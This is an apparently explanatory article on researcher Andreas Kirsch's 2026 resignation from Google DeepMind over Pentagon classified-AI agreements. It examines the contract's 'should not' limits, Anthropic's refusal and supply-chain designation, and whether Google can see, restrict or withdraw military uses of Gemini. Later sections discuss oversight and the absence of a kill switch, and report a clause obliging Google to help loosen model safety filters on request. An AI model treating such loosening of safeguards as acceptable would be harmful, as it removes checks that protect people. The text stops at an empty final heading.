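# Andreas Kirsch's resignation from Google DeepMind over Pentagon AI deals

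## Who Andreas Kirsch is and what Google agreed with the Pentagon

Andreas Kirsch is a machine-learning researcher who resigned in October 2026 from Google DeepMind, the London-based division of Google that builds its Gemini models. He left over Google's supply of AI to the US military. An April 2026 agreement allows the military to use Gemini models for classified work. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Kirsch told the BBC that the company's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for deploying AI safely in such settings. He also doubted that Google could track what the military does with its technology.

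Governance here means the rules, bodies and checks that determine what a company does with its AI and hold decision-makers to account. Google wrote its first public rules on military AI after a staff revolt in 2018, and dropped the strictest of them in 2025. Kirsch was away from the company when it wrote the rules but was on its staff when it made the 2025 change.

### Kirsch's career

Kirsch comes from Romania and grew up in southern Germany, according to *Andreas Kirsch*, his profile page at OATML, his former research group at Oxford. He studied computer science and mathematics at the Technical University of Munich. He then joined Google in Zürich as a software engineer in July 2013, according to his GitHub profile (BlackHC), and stayed for a little over three years, working on testing infrastructure, response times and user interfaces.

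In October 2016 he moved to DeepMind in London as a research engineer. His job was to make other people's research run faster. He wrote low-level code for graphics processors to speed up TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, and set up automatic tests to catch changes that made a learning system perform worse. He left in August 2017.

The only part of his career that touched on politics was the first half of 2018, when he was a resident fellow at Newspeak House, a London meeting place for people who work on technology and public life. He worked there on a series of events about AI and politics. That October he began a doctorate at Oxford under Yarin Gal, whose group studies how neural networks can represent the uncertainty in their predictions. He finished in summer 2023.

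*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019), a paper from early in Kirsch's doctorate, gives a fair idea of the work. Training a model usually takes many labelled examples, and labels can be expensive, as when a specialist has to examine a medical scan. In active learning, the model helps to choose which examples a person should label next. An existing method called BALD scores each example by how much its label would reveal about the right settings for the model. The score is high where several plausible versions of the model are each confident but disagree with one another. If a researcher takes the ten highest-scoring examples at once, they may be near copies of each other, and labelling a second copy teaches the model very little. *BatchBALD* scores the whole batch together, so that information shared between two examples counts only once. On a standard set of handwritten digits,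 the new method typically needed 200 labelled examples to reach 95% accuracy, against 250 for BALD. When the researchers tripled the training set with slightly noisy copies of every digit, BALD did worse than picking examples at random, while the new method still performed well.

After Oxford, Kirsch spent a year at the image-generation company Midjourney, where his work included personalisation and synthetic data. He returned to Google DeepMind in September 2024, this time as a research scientist. By then his publications had moved towards large models. His publication list in ML Anthology's *Kirsch, Andreas* includes a 2024 paper on filtering training text for language models, a 2025 paper on how these models pick the next word, and a paper of his own on why very large models may get worse at detecting gaps in what they have learned.

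None of these jobs was in policy, law or government sales. His Oxford page lists an interest in the ethics and safety of AI, which fits with the Newspeak House fellowship, but Google hired him each time to do technical work. He therefore criticizes Google's governance as an employee who built the technology and watched the company's decisions from the research side. Nothing in his published record shows that he negotiated or reviewed the Pentagon agreement, which limits what he could know first-hand about its terms. This matters less for his complaint about governance, since employees can observe whether a company explains its decisions to them.

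### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse surveillance drone footage to help find targets. Google was the Pentagon's partner on it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) describes how that partnership ended in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract. Kirsch had left DeepMind in 2017.

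Google then published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan reports that the protest also left Google wary of defence work in general for some years.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google also responded by cracking down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. She said this had made it harder for staff to organise, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened them further. Nolan left in protest, but a current DeepMind researcher who spoke to the magazine anonymously agreed that it had become harder to mount the kind of pushback that ended Maven.

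In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Kirsch had rejoined the company about five months earlier, when it still publicly ruled out such work. Google writes in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* that it revised the principles to reflect its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks of AI. EconoTimes reports that in the 2025 revision Google also cited global competition over the technology and called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security.

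In the revised principles, Google still commits to human oversight, testing and safeguards, and to acting in line with international law and human rights. These commitments are harder for an outsider to check than a promise not to build AI for weapons, which can be compared with what the company sells. Whoever carries out the review decides what oversight is "appropriate". Responding to Kirsch, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Since February 2025, protection against misuse has therefore depended more on the quality of that internal review, which Kirsch came to distrust.

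### Anthropic's refusal

The terms that Google accepted in April 2026 came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a Google competitor that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

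Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, describes how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon unfolded. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policies forbid it. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

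The label keeps Claude off the Pentagon's own computers and also stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the rulings conflict. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judge held the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said that day that it disagreed and was considering further review.

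Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. On that view, a supplier's ability to restrain its own model can count as a security risk. This reasoning matters for every company in this market. If a company wants to keep some say over military use, as Kirsch thought Google should be able to do responsibly, the department may treat that control as a defect.

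By April, Google had seen a competitor refuse and be shut out within days, but it did not yet have that ruling. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had meanwhile accepted the Pentagon's language. OpenAI's acceptance led some customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nolan notes that Google could say in its defence that it was far from the only company to agree and that refusing could have carried serious legal and business risks.

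### The April agreement and the 1 May announcement

Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon in late April 2026. The news site The Information reported in the last week of that month that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract. The blog post *The AI Crisis Is the Governance* (flyingpenguin, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and xAI as winners of $200 million Pentagon contracts in July 2025. The April agreement may have amended Google's 2025 contract.

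In May 2025 Google's cloud business said that the Pentagon had authorised two of its products for secret data. One was an air-gapped appliance, which has no connection to any outside network, including Google's. Google said at the time that customers could run Gemini at the secret and top secret levels. In April 2026 the range of purposes for which the military could use Gemini on classified systems changed more than the ability to run it there.

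Some Google researchers had expected the agreement. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not sign and largely ignored his warnings that it would. This is the recollection of someone who quit over the agreement, but it suggests that even staff who pressed the leadership about it did not get a reliable picture of its intentions. When news of a likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against it.

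It is less clear how openly Google told its staff about the signed agreement. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Google announced the contract in April, and that the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who resigned in the same month as Kirsch, stopped work the next day. But the anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said Google had never clearly told employees that it was negotiating or had signed the contract, and that many still did not know. The closest Google came was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Both accounts can be true, since a company can confirm a deal to the press without telling its own staff directly.

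The government's announcement came on Friday 1 May. The Pentagon, which now goes by the name Department of War, said that it had made agreements with leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Early reports differ on the number of companies. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counted six in its headline and mentioned Google separately, because the press had already reported Google's deal that week. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains the rest: the morning's announcement covered seven companies, and the department added Oracle a few hours later. The final list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* has eight names:

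- SpaceX
- OpenAI
- Google
- NVIDIA
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms*, the agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to grade how sensitive the data on a system may be, and level 6 is for secret information. Officials described the purpose as "lawful operational use". They expected the AI to help combine data from many sources, give commanders a clearer view of a situation and support decisions in combat.

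## What Kirsch said in public before he resigned

Google signed the agreement on Monday 27 April 2026, and by the next day Kirsch was criticising it under his own name. He objected at first to the decision itself, and by the end of June to how Google DeepMind makes such decisions.

### The April posts

On 28 April Kirsch posted on X that the deal was "shameful". He also wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed right now to be Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) also attributes the words "incredibly ashamed" to an interview with Business Insider. Kirsch told Business Insider that he had woken up to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared.

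Kirsch did not understand how the deal was "doing the right thing", a phrase from the code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also thought it violated "don't be evil", Google's older motto, "quite clearly on many levels". Neither phrase comes with a procedure for deciding whether a contract meets it, so at this stage he was appealing to the conscience of the people in charge.

Kirsch objected specifically to classified work. He said he was "speechless at Google signing a deal to use our AI models for classified tasks". The Pentagon was already a large Gemini customer. Gemini had powered GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for all defence personnel, since December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents to the department's workforce of three million for unclassified work. The researchers who built the model have little chance of learning what the military does with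 it on a classified network.

Kirsch was harshest about the contract's wording. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons unless people keep appropriate oversight, and that Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. Kirsch called the limits "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin" and wrote that readers should feel insulted. Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, similarly said that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Kirsch had a good case if he meant that the limits were unenforceable, but "meaningless" is too strong if he meant that they could have no effect, since officials sometimes respect limits that nobody can enforce.

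He added that he felt sorry for Google's communications teams, because there were "no excuses to explain this away". The company's leaders said little at first. Transformer reports that staff learned of the signing from news stories shared in group chats. In Monday's internal newsletter, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had written only that the company supported a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, stayed silent on the deal after the news broke, though both posted that day about the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate. Google later told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so (Fortune, 2026).

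In the April remarks that the press quoted, Kirsch condemned Google's choice and did not ask for a new rule or a new body. Google could have met his complaint by choosing differently.

### The June essay

On 19 June, in a reply to Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, Kirsch said that he could no longer leave the consequences of more capable AI to others. This was a change for him, because he had spent most of his career getting models to learn faster or from fewer examples while other people dealt with policy.

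On 30 June Kirsch published a long essay on X. He argued that Google DeepMind had relied on its safety culture and on personal trust to keep its decisions sound, and that this approach failed when the Pentagon agreement tested it, because trust is not governance. He said employees should therefore demand independent oversight, transparency and accountability, and that union recognition was perhaps the most realistic route.

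Kirsch's description of DeepMind has good outside support. Alex Turner, the researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, published an essay in Transformer in July that quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. Hassabis tried to get safety guarantees when he sold the company to Google. He told his biographer that he had at first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on whether the people involved deserved trust. He later decided to put his energy into "creating real trust" instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. Kirsch was therefore criticising something close to a deliberate policy.

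One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior management had also urged employees during the negotiations to trust the leadership to make the right call. Sofia Liguori, who later resigned too, gave Bloomberg a similar account and complained that "it's all left very broad".

Dean's case illustrates Kirsch's distinction between trust and governance. In late February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Dean wrote publicly that mass surveillance violates the US constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and that such systems are prone to misuse. More than 100 employees urged him to refuse any military deal that crossed basic lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They had some reason to trust him, since he had publicly said what they believed. Google signed anyway. Dean may have argued against the deal and lost, or he may have thought the terms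 acceptable. Staff had no way to find out, and no body they could take the question to.

Kirsch demanded transparency, independent oversight and accountability. With transparency, employees would have known that spring that Google was negotiating, and on what terms, while they could still object. With independent oversight, the contract would have gone to someone whose job did not depend on the executives who wanted it. Accountability would at least have required those executives to explain why they signed after telling staff they would not. These measures would be just as useful if Hassabis and Dean were both acting in good faith under heavy pressure.

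The main argument for a union is bargaining power. A company can ignore one ashamed researcher or punish a small group. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Staff can organise a union without waiting for the board to create a new committee, but recognition would not give them control over contracts. Under Britain's statutory procedure, a recognised union can make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to discuss military sales.

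Some of the staff who wanted a union hoped for much more. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that a union might win them a seat in the ethics review, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board. That sounds a lot like what Hassabis had wanted for himself. Turner complains that Hassabis had a seat for every contract Turner discusses, and asks what it produced. A union representative would have one advantage over Hassabis, because management could not choose or replace that person. But without a vote that counts or a right to publish objections, the representative might achieve no more than he did.

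### What one contract can prove

The company's assurances to its staff did not hold in April, when a powerful customer wanted something the company had said it would refuse. A safeguard against military misuse matters in that situation, because almost any arrangement will look adequate when leaders, staff and customers want roughly the same thing. This one failure is enough to show that trust was a poor sole safeguard at Google DeepMind. It is much weaker evidence about other companies and cannot show that trust never works inside one, but Kirsch's argument does not need a claim that broad.

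In 2018, Google employees got their way on Project Maven even though the company had no independent body to review military work. They succeeded through pressure, at a time when Google was more afraid of losing its engineers. This fits Kirsch's case for a union better than his case for independent oversight.

A harder objection is that Google had the wrong leaders, and that better ones would have refused under the same structure. Anthropic did refuse. In the discussion under *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a commenter asked Turner whether the remedy was "trustless institutional forms" or better leaders. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic has independent trustees as well as leaders who refused. Comparing the two companies therefore cannot settle whether leaders or structure made the difference. The public story of Anthropic's refusal is about its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and does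 not show that the trustees were decisive.

OpenAI's history is also awkward for Kirsch. In November 2023 its board, which had formal power over the company and a duty to put its mission before profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Independent oversight failed the first time the board used it against a popular leader. So a new oversight body at Google would need both legal authority and employees or shareholders willing to back it when it made an expensive decision.

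In April Kirsch said he felt "incredibly ashamed", but in June he asked for better governance, which would have improved Google's process without guaranteeing a refusal. An independent panel might have considered what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, approved the same contract, and put its reasons on record. That would have largely met the demands in his June essay, but he would presumably have felt no better. Oversight can make a bad decision less likely and easier to contest, but someone who thinks Google should never do this work needs a prohibition, such as the weapons pledge the company dropped in 2025.

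Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, responded to the essay by arguing that corporate governance and national governance should check each other. This helps with a problem in Kirsch's proposal, which doesn't settle why a company's staff or trustees should be able to overrule an elected government on defence. If each side checks the other, neither decides everything. The law limits what a company may build and sell, and the company can decline to take part in uses that it thinks the law has failed to restrain. Allowing "any lawful government purpose" removes most of the company's check, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much a company can lose by insisting on keeping it. Stronger governance inside Google would therefore not be enough unless the government also tolerated suppliers that set conditions.

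In June Kirsch still wanted to pursue all this from inside the company, which fits the remedy he proposed. A union needs members who work there, and demands for transparency carry more weight from people the company wants to keep. If the only fault had been one shameful decision, employees could have done little after April except accept it or leave. Kirsch blamed how the company was run, which gave employees something to change and gave him a reason to stay a while longer. Turner, who had also worked on the problem from inside, reached the opposite conclusion and had quit by July.

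## The resignation in October 2026 and how it was reported

Kirsch stayed at Google DeepMind for another three months after his June essay. He resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons to the BBC, which published its report on 21 October. By then he had been in his second job at the company for about two years and had openly disagreed with it over the Pentagon agreement for about five months.

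The exact date of his resignation is not public. EconoTimes, relaying the BBC, says only that he resigned "earlier in October". That could mean the day he gave notice or his last day of work, which can be months apart at Google. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned over the same agreement. His resignation became public in June, but he was due to work out his notice until 31 August, according to Business Today (2026). Kirsch may therefore still have been employed by Google when the BBC report came out.

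There is no known resignation letter or announcement from Kirsch, which is a little surprising because he had published his April criticism and June essay himself. It is also unclear why he left in October rather than in April, when he was angriest, or in the summer, when Alex Turner left. As of early December, there were no public reports of a new job or of any further statement from him about Google.

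### His two claims

Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not good enough for the company to deploy AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings. This objection follows on from his June essay and leaves open the possibility that better oversight might make some military work acceptable. His April posts had left much less room for that.

He also told the BBC that Google has little ability to know or control how the Pentagon uses its AI. In April he had attacked the wording of the contract's limits, but this criticism was about what happens after Google hands over the model. Even well-written limits are worth little if nobody at Google can tell whether the Pentagon keeps to them. Google might also have no right to stop a use it does learn about.

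Either claim could be true without the other. Google could set up an excellent review board that learns nothing about what happens on a classified network, or it could receive full records of how the military uses Gemini and have nobody with the authority to act on them. Google could fix its own governance alone, but it would need the Pentagon's consent to see more of what the military does or to gain a veto.

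The union or independent panel that Kirsch proposed in June could have examined the agreement before Google signed it, and could still press the company to renegotiate, but neither could supervise a use that Google itself cannot see. If Kirsch had come to believe this by October, he had less reason to keep working for change from inside the company. That is a guess about his thinking, and he is not known to have given it as his reason for leaving.

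### Who spoke to him and who repeated it

The BBC is the only outlet known to have interviewed Kirsch about his resignation. EconoTimes covered it three days later and credited the BBC for both the resignation and the governance claim. It left out his other claim, about what Google can know and control.

EconoTimes added some reporting of its own, discussing the resignations alongside the War Department's May announcement and Google's earlier statements about running Gemini on classified systems. This context helps explain the dispute but adds no evidence about why Kirsch left.

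Israel's ynet drew on the BBC report a day after it came out, in a Hebrew article titled *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest* (2026). The article described current and former employees who worried about how much human oversight there would be at critical moments and whether anyone could verify that it took place. This is close to Kirsch's claim about visibility and suggests he was not alone in making it. But the article does not name these employees, and because it draws on the BBC report, it may well describe some of the same interviews.

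No outlet is known to have confirmed Kirsch's departure independently, but there is little reason to doubt it. He spoke under his own name, and in its reply to the BBC, as EconoTimes relays it, Google defended how it reviews contracts and did not dispute that he had left.

How many people left is much less certain. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. ynet summarized this as "a group of employees" who had resigned in protest, which could suggest that they acted together. Hindustan Times also used the plural in its headline, *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026). EconoTimes names two, Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, and nothing public shows that they coordinated.

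### Why Liguori drew more attention

Liguori left a much fuller public record of her departure than Kirsch did.

| | Andreas Kirsch | Sofia Liguori |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Research scientist | Research engineer |
| Joined | 2024, after a first spell in 2016–17 | 2023 |
| After the April agreement | Criticised it publicly and stayed | Stopped work the day after Google announced it |
| Departure | October, exact date not public | Last day 20 October |
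| Resignation letter | None known | Sent to colleagues and posted online |
| Main interview about leaving | BBC | The Intercept |

Biddle interviewed her several times by phone and text for an article that The Intercept published on 21 October, the same day as the BBC report. The Intercept lists the reading time as 12 minutes. The EconoTimes article takes two minutes to read and gives her and Kirsch two sentences each, but it covers her first and draws on her own written account, while it takes Kirsch's account from the BBC.

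None of the October headlines from The Intercept, EconoTimes, ynet or Hindustan Times mentions Kirsch, although in April IBTimes UK had begun its headline with his words "incredibly ashamed". The most likely explanation is that Liguori gave reporters a date, a letter, a photograph and hours of her time. Both the BBC and The Intercept published the day after she left. Kirsch had resigned earlier in the month and, as far as is publicly known, gave one interview.

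Kirsch's complaint is also harder to put in a headline than Liguori's. Liguori objected to working for a company that would help to kill people, while Kirsch's argument was about whether a company has the right checks in place. Biddle distinguishes Liguori from the wave of AI researchers who had quit over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity. Kirsch has something in common with both, because he left over a contract already in force but his worries in June had extended to more capable AI in general.

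The imbalance affected how the public understood the October resignations. The Hindustan Times headline used the phrase "ethical concerns", which covers both Liguori and Kirsch but fits Liguori's refusal to do military work better than Kirsch's conclusion that Google cannot oversee it. A reader who assumed both held Liguori's position would miss that Kirsch's objection could, at least in principle, be answered with evidence about Google's procedures.

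### Reports that had him leaving too early

Two items from the summer describe Kirsch as having left the company well before he resigned. On 12 June, Business Today's article on Mayrhofer said that Kirsch had "cited a similar reason to leave the company". He still worked there, and on 30 June he published an essay about how staff could change the company. The article relied on a Business Insider report for its account of Mayrhofer, and Business Insider had quoted Kirsch's criticism in April. Someone may have taken Kirsch's shame about the deal to mean that he had quit over it.

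In July, a summary on the news aggregator Digg called Kirsch a former DeepMind employee, about three months before he resigned. It also presented an ironic post of his as a sincere defence of the company, which reversed his position.

These mistakes also affect how readers judge Kirsch's essay. He was still an employee when he wrote it, and he publicly criticised his own management and named the company. That makes the essay better evidence that he meant what he wrote than it would be if he had left by June and had nothing more to lose at Google. A search for the date of his resignation can still return the wrong month.

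The October coverage also contains errors. ynet dates Google's Project Nimbus contract to 2024, although The Intercept was already reporting on the project in July 2022. The error is unrelated to Kirsch, but it is a reason to be careful with details available only secondhand.

### What one interview can establish

An on-the-record interview is good evidence of the reasons a person gives for resigning, but weaker evidence that these were the only reasons, since people seldom leave a job for a single cause and may prefer to mention the most principled one. Kirsch had objected to the agreement within a day of its signing and set out his complaint about governance in June, while he still worked at Google DeepMind, so he did not invent either objection to explain his departure.

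His judgement of Google's governance carries some weight as testimony, because he could see how the company treated its researchers before and after it signed. But he was a research scientist, and lawyers and executives might have carried out a serious review without telling him. That would support his complaint about transparency, but it would not prove that the review was inadequate.

The interview cannot establish what the contract contains. Kirsch is not known to have read it, and a critic's description would be no substitute for the text. Press reports of the wording also differ. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, wrote in October that the agreement "imposes limits" on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. The wording reported in the spring was the much weaker "should not". The October article could therefore lead readers to think that Google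 had won binding restrictions, when the spring reporting suggests it had won very little.

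## What the contract lets Google see and stop

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the April agreement. Any test of Kirsch's claim, that Google has little ability to know or control how the military uses its AI, therefore has to start from a leak. The Information described the terms on 28 April 2026, citing one person familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of that report, which gives four main terms:

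- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system is "not intended for", and "should not be used for", two purposes unless people keep appropriate oversight and control. One is mass surveillance inside the United States, and the other is autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets.
- The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
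- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Reuters could not verify the report, but other sources support parts of it. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal itself. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard, and a Google spokesperson said that AI "should not be used" for those two purposes without appropriate human oversight, which is close to the leaked wording. The clauses on vetoes and filters have no such support. Alex Turner repeated both in a post on X, but he had learned of the signing from a Signal group and may have relied on the same report.

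Few details of the contract are public. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They include Google's original contract of July 2025 (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). But the only released document that covers work on classified networks is OpenAI's, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for Google's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a report by The Information that the full details are classified, so they may stay secret.

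Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Pete Hegseth on 6 July that his department had disclosed nothing about the May agreements except that they permitted "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms of the agreements with all eight companies and for any changes proposed during the negotiations.

Control over a model that a customer already has consists of three powers: forbidding a use, seeing how people use the model, and changing or withdrawing it. Google's position differs for each.

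### Forbidding a use

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty. If one side breaks it, the other can start a dispute, claim a remedy or perhaps end the agreement. "Should not" normally records what the parties think is right, and "not intended for" describes a product's purpose. If the Pentagon used Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, Google could cite the sentence containing those phrases in a complaint, but it would struggle to show a breach. A lawyer might argue that the words "the parties agree" give the sentence some weight when a court interprets the rest of the contract, but the clause denying Google a veto makes that argument harder.

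That clause covers only lawful decisions, so on paper Google has not given up the right to object to illegal ones. But Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that under an "any lawful use" standard the government interprets the law first, and is often the only one to do so at the moment of use. A supplier that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling.

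As reported, Google's clause also uses the vague word "appropriate" and names nobody outside the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses the same word in requiring designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked Hegseth how his department determines what level is appropriate.

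Replacing "should" with "shall" would have helped Google less than it seems. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek relief later, usually in the form of money. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the government's main procurement rules. Under these, a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. These agreements are also harder for outsiders to find because they are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website, as Jack Poulson notes in his newsletter.

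If the leak is accurate, Kirsch was right about Google's power to stop the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google has no reported right to forbid a lawful use, and its two stated limits hold only if the Pentagon chooses to respect them.

### Seeing how the military uses the model

When a business uses Gemini over the internet, its requests travel to Google's servers, where Google can scan them for abuse. A classified network works differently. When the Pentagon authorised Google's isolated cloud for Secret data, Leigh Palmer, a vice-president in Google's public-sector business, wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (2025) that it could run in data centres managed by Google or at forward military locations. The Pentagon had already authorised it for Top Secret work, and Gemini was available at both levels.

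Google also sells a portable version, the air-gapped appliance, which fits in a rugged case. Palmer says it can stay disconnected "indefinitely" and process data where soldiers have no reliable connection. She lists speech recognition, translation and reading text from images among its tools, but does not mention Gemini. There is therefore better evidence that Gemini runs in secure data centres than that it runs on the appliance.

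Nearly 600 Google employees had made the same objection as Kirsch in their April letter to Sundar Pichai. They wrote that once the model ran on an isolated classified network, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

Turner reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that managers inside Google offered the reassurance that the Pentagon would get only "API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. The term describes how the customer reaches the model, not where the model runs. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own secure cluster and that the requests never leave it, which Palmer's account makes plausible. If Turner is right, the managers' statement was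 true but should not have reassured anyone about oversight.

Even on an isolated network, some Google employees with security clearances may work beside the machines. Palmer describes the platform as "physically located and managed by Google", although she also writes that agencies can control and manage their own infrastructure. The employees may also have records to look at, because Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists audit logging, monitoring and two versions of Gemini among the services covered by the secret-level authorisation. But an audit log may show only who used a service and when, not the text of a request.

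A cleared operator who saw a troubling request could not freely describe it to an uncleared colleague in London. The phrase "Google can see" is therefore ambiguous, because a few employees might learn something that the company's researchers and ethics reviewers could never discuss.

Anthropic's experience is the best comparison. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in its court case against the Pentagon that it had no visibility into its models once the military deployed them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, because it was answering the charge that it might sabotage military systems. But Turner notes that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran, although the company had a very strong reason to find out. Unlike Anthropic,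 Google supplies the cloud as well as the model, which could give it more visibility or control.

Google also probably knows more about the general purposes of the work than about individual uses. The 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained were for prototypes in areas such as intelligence, logistics and "warfighting", and they involve close work between company engineers and the department. Engineers who adapt a tool for a military task know what the task is, but not what an analyst asks the tool or what a commander does with the answer. Kirsch's claim is strong as a description of what Google headquarters can observe from day to day. It would go too far if it meant that nobody at Google has any idea what the military wants the technology for.

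### Changing or withdrawing the model

Developers train models such as Gemini to decline some requests, and separate filters can screen the models' inputs and outputs. Under the reported agreement, Google must help the government adjust these safeguards.

A military customer could have good reasons to want such a clause. For example, a filter built for the public might block a bomb-disposal team's question about explosives. The main question is who decides how much the filters can be changed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. His reading goes a little beyond the reported wording, under which Google helps with adjustments. Nobody outside the deal knows whether Google may refuse a request or how long it may take to act on one.

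Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo suggests how he would want such a dispute to end. In it, he ordered "any lawful use" clauses and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

The clause may still give Google some information. If the department needs the company's help to loosen a filter on a subject, Google would learn from the request that somebody wants to use Gemini for that subject. Google could record these requests and tell its own reviewers about any that were not classified, though this would give it only a narrow view of military use.

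Google cannot quickly withdraw a model from a network it has no connection to, because it cannot switch the model off remotely. It could stop supplying new versions, or end the contract if the contract allows that, but neither step would undo a use that had already happened. The military might also refuse to give the model up. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported during the Iran war that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told commanders to stop using it. Anthropic refused the department's terms but promised a smooth handover that would avoid disrupting military operations. A supplier can still credibly threaten to leave in the long run, even though it cannot easily withdraw its model during a war.

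### A hypothetical request to rank targets

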